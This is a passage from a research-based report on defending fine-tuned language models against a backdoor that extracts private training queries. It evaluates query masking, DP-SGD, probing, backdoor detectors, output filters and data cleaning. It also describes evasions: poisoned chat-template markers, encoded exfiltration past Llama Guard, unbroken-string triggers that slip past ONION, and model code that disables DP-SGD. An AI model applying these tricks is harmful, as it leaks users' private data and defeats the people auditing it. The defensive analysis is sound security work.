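In tests by Zhang and colleagues, leaving the query tokens out of the loss during fine-tuning almost stops the attack. Common training software already supports this change. The researchers still conclude that none of the defences they investigated is satisfactory.

### Query masking

Masking leaves only the response terms in the loss. The model still reads the query while it learns the response, but training no longer raises the probability of the query's words. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Dolly with the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B. The mean match ratio fell from 29.8 to 5.2 and the best-of-ten score from 63.5 to 14.3. Both masked scores are below the unmodified baseline's 13.4 and 27.4, probably because the baseline was trained with a loss on the queries and learned the typical phrasing of Dolly's questions.

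The test covers one model, one dataset and ten replies per opening word. Zhang and colleagues give no query extraction ratio for the masked model, so thousands of samples might still reveal some real queries. Masking also gives no formal guarantee, since the queries still influence the parameter updates through the responses. Feng and Tramèr's attack on BERT captures inputs without any loss on them, although the attacker must read the weights. Still, the drop is large, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

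Zhang and colleagues present the result as proof that the attack needs a loss on queries. They don't count masking as a defence, and they base their verdict on probing, longer fine-tuning and DP-SGD. That verdict is too pessimistic for an insurer that can mask its queries.

### What training software does by default

Zhang and colleagues used TRL version 0.15.1, which computed the loss on all tokens by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows that in older versions, a developer who wanted masking had to add a component that located the start of each answer. By version 0.20.0, Hugging Face had made masking the default for data that stores prompts and completions separately.

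Chat data is different because TRL treats a conversation stored as a list of messages like ordinary text, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation (version 1.12.0). The loss therefore includes the user's turns unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. The documentation's quick-start example trains on multi-turn conversations without setting this option. The loss also includes the user's query if the developer's own formatting function merges query and response into one text.

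Other tools handle training on prompts differently. According to LlamaFactory's *Arguments*, the tool does not train on prompts by default. For instruction data, torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, trains on both sides of the conversation by default, according to its documentation. Axolotl's *Template-free prompt construction* describes masking, set with `train_on_inputs: false`, as one of the tool's most popular features.

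| Tool and data | Default loss |
|---|---|
| TRL 1.12.0, separate prompt and completion | response only |
| TRL 1.12.0, list of chat messages | query and response |
| TRL 1.12.0, plain or merged text | everything |
| LlamaFactory | response only |
| torchtune, instruction data | query and response |

Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same examples and have very different exposure. It is safer to set the masking option explicitly and then check it. A contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* recommends inspecting one real batch before training. Masked tokens have the label −100, so a query token with any other label still counts towards the loss.

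A potentially malicious provider is an extra reason to check which tokens count towards the loss. TRL's option for chat data finds the assistant's turns by markers in the chat template. TRL adds these markers itself for well-known model families, but for other models it uses the template that comes with the model, which the provider wrote. A provider could put the markers around the user's turns and so bring the queries back into the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test this trick, and inspecting one batch would expose it.

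### What masking costs and leaves open

Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the masked model answered questions, so their test doesn't show how much masking hurts performance. Deep Paper, a site that explains research papers, describes a study of this question and highlights the ratio of input length to output length. That makes sense, because if each example pairs a long document with a one-word label, masking leaves almost nothing to learn from except the label. The insurer's examples have full replies, so masking would probably hurt its model less. A developer who finds that the query loss helps could give it a small weight instead of removing it, but Zhang and colleagues tested only full weight and none.

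Masking does not protect the responses, because the model still learns to write them. If an adviser's reply repeats a customer's account number or quotes a complaint, that text still counts towards the loss. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor doesn't target responses, but a provider could try to train one that does.

Masking queries doesn't apply when a company trains a model on plain text such as its manuals, contracts or emails, because there are no queries to mask and every token belongs in the loss. Liu and colleagues extracted emails from models trained this way, but they had more access than a chat customer has. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the newer backdoor recovers queries, so it is unknown whether it would also recover documents.

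Masking also wouldn't stop the attack that Li, Zhou and colleagues hid in a model's program code, because the victim's masking applies only to the original training examples. The hidden code finds secrets in the inputs, turns them into new training examples and adds its own loss for them.

### Probing for the backdoor

A suspicious developer could ask the model for its training queries. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly, assuming the developer doesn't know the exact trigger. When the trigger was a plain English request, a reworded request recovered 26.7% of the private queries from the backdoored model and 4.6% from an unmodified one. When the trigger did not resemble a natural request, the same probe recovered 6.2%, although the real trigger still recovered 35.9%. The probe's best-of-ten match ratio on that model was 22.0, slightly below the unmodified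 model's 22.6.

A high result is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a low result is weak evidence that the model is safe. The developer also needs a comparison, such as a trusted model fine-tuned on the same data, to tell whether a result is high.

Testing for memorisation directly may be more useful. The insurer has both the weights and the private queries, so it can let the model write the user's turn, as Barbero and colleagues did, and count how many private queries appear. If the shortcut explanation is right, a model that can't write those queries as the user shouldn't be able to write them in response to any trigger the provider chose. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the user's turn to explain the attack but did not evaluate this test as a defence.

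The same sampling might even reveal the trigger if a developer did it before fine-tuning. The loss in backdoor training also covered the user's turn, so the model learned to write the extraction instruction there. If Zhang and colleagues trained on all their backdoor pairs and ordinary examples, about half the user turns were extraction instructions, and a developer who sampled a few dozen user turns should see some. A provider could prevent this by leaving the instruction out of the loss, so the check would catch only providers who had not done so.

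### DP-SGD

DP-SGD limits how much any single example can change the model. For each example i in a batch of B, it computes the gradient g_i and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C. It then adds random noise to the sum:

update direction = (1/B) [Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise].

The noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate, where the developer chooses σ. The result is a guarantee with two parameters, ε and δ. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, and M is the training procedure, then for any set S of possible outcomes

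Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 4, apart from the small δ, including an example in the training data can make an outcome at most about 55 times as likely. At ε = 100 the factor is about 10^43, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 MATH problems with DP-SGD and measured accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems:

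| Privacy budget ε | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Match ratio, mean / best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No DP-SGD | 14.0 | 50.9 / 83.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.3 / 4.2 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.2 / 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.1 / 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.0 / 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 / 3.0 |

DP-SGD stopped the extraction, but it left the model unfit for its purpose, solving between 6 and 23 problems instead of 70. Training also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time.

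Extraction probably failed at ε = 100 because the clipping and noise kept the model from learning much about the problems. The formal guarantee can't explain the failure. A model that had learned only the problems' usual phrasing would probably score above 1.3, since the unmodified baselines on Dolly and Finance scored between 8.9 and 23.7. Between ε = 4 and ε = 100, accuracy rose while extraction barely changed, so reducing the noise further might restore more accuracy before the leak returns, but Zhang and colleagues did not test budgets above 100.

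They also do not report the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DP-SGD only blocked new learning or also damaged abilities the model already had. They describe their choice of privacy parameters but do not mention searching for the best batch size, learning rate or clipping limit, all of which affect the result. For example, the formula above divides the noise by the batch size B, so the same noise has less effect in a larger batch. One DP-SGD setup failed, but this does not show that private fine-tuning must fail.

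Other results also show that DP-SGD substantially reduces performance. Zhang and colleagues say the trade-off is consistent with 2025 findings by Du, Liu and Cao and by Tran, Liu and Xiong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that DP-SGD at ε = 4 cut their own attack's success to 0%, but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model depends on fine-tuning for its ability. This still suggests that some of the improvement can survive at an ε where the MATH model solved only six problems.

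DP-SGD's guarantee covers one example at a time. If a customer's details appear in twenty examples, that customer's protection is much weaker. DP-SGD also has to run on code the developer trusts. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that malicious model code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off during training.

Masking looks like the better first choice for protecting queries. DP-SGD makes more sense when the sensitive text is in the responses or in plain documents, where masking can't help.

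### Removing or detecting the backdoor

The usual ways to remove a backdoor are poorly suited to this one. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the methods listed in a 2024 survey and argue that none is practical against this attack, though they tested only further fine-tuning.

Further fine-tuning on clean data can make a model forget a backdoor, but here the clean data are the private data, and training for more epochs increased the leak. Weight merging averages the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the existing methods need either the provider's training data, D1, or a clean model trained on it, and the developer has neither. This argument is weaker when the attacker has only re-released someone else's model, because the original is public and the developer could merge with it or, more simply, use it instead.

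Unlearning methods train a model to stop responding to a trigger, so the developer must find the trigger first. The provider can choose any text as the trigger.

Input filters look for triggers in incoming messages. One of them, ONION, deletes each word in turn and flags those whose removal makes the message much more predictable to a language model. Zhang and colleagues say such filters don't apply because their trigger is a separate instruction, not a word hidden in an ordinary message. But a service could still block whole messages that look like nonsense, and nonsense triggers were the best at evading probing in their tests. The provider could then switch to a fluent, harmless-looking sentence unrelated to training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues got past ONION by writing their trigger as one unbroken string. ONION had no separate words to delete, and the attack still succeeded 99.89% of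 the time.

Newer detectors mostly look for recognisably bad or fixed outputs, which this backdoor doesn't produce. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeatedly feed a model's reply back to it as the next message, so that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data. The method found backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of its alarms were correct. But all the backdoors in the study output explicit malicious strings, which the tester must be able to recognise. An insurance question stolen from a private dataset looks harmless to anyone who doesn't have that dataset.

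Hasan and Hossain review two other detectors. BAIT searches for a target text whose words strongly predict one another across many harmless prompts. ICLScan requires the tester to know what type of output the backdoor produces, and it can't detect backdoors whose output changes. The stolen queries change with every private dataset, so both methods seem poorly suited to detecting this kind of backdoor.

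BAIT might have more success with the nonsense reply that identifies descendants of the released model and the apology for unused opening words, because these outputs are fixed or nearly fixed. But the provider can leave both out of the attack.

### Filters, rate limits and cleaner data

Zhang and colleagues did not test the remaining measures, so the case for them rests on how the attack works and on evidence from other attacks.

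The insurer knows which queries it wants to keep private, so it could compare every reply with them and block any reply that shares a long run of words with a private query. For 5,000 queries, this would take very little computing. Zhang and colleagues suggest future research on filtering training data from outputs.

Such a filter should ignore text that the customer has just typed. Otherwise it would block ordinary replies that repeat the question, and outsiders could test guesses about the fine-tuning data by asking the model to repeat a sentence and seeing whether the service blocks the reply.

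A provider might respond by training the backdoor to disguise its output. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, 23% of stolen secrets got past Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, when they were in plain text, and 94% did when they were encoded. Encoding would also defeat a filter that compares replies word for word with a list of private texts, which Llama Guard doesn't do. Disguise would be harder for the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, because their model would have to encode or translate each query while writing it and could make a mistake at any step.

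Rate limits would hinder this attack because it needs thousands of replies. They offer less protection against Li, Zhou and colleagues' attack, which they estimate needs fewer than 900 requests to collect about 850 secrets. A service could also watch for many near-identical messages across accounts. An attacker could vary the wording in response, but the reworded request recovered only 26.7%, which suggests that this would reduce the theft without stopping it.

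Removing secrets from the data before training limits the damage from any leak. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend this for passwords and keys, but they list cases where it was incomplete. For example, Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

The rules that their attack uses to find secrets indicate how well automatic cleaning could work. In 18,302 emails not used to develop them, the rules found 98.9% of the sensitive items overall but only 92.7% of postal addresses. Only about a fifth of the passages flagged as addresses contained one, so a developer would have to delete a lot of harmless text or review it by hand. Cleaning also doesn't protect the commercial value of the queries, since a question without its account number is still useful to a competitor.

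Finally, the insurer can be careful about where it gets its model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, which makes it easier for a single participant to add a backdoor. Downloading the original release from its maker's own account avoids backdoors added by later participants, but not one added by the maker. Li, Zhou and colleagues also advise against running program code that comes with a model. Refusing to run such code would block their attack, but not a backdoor in the weights, and it would rule out nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face, which require it.
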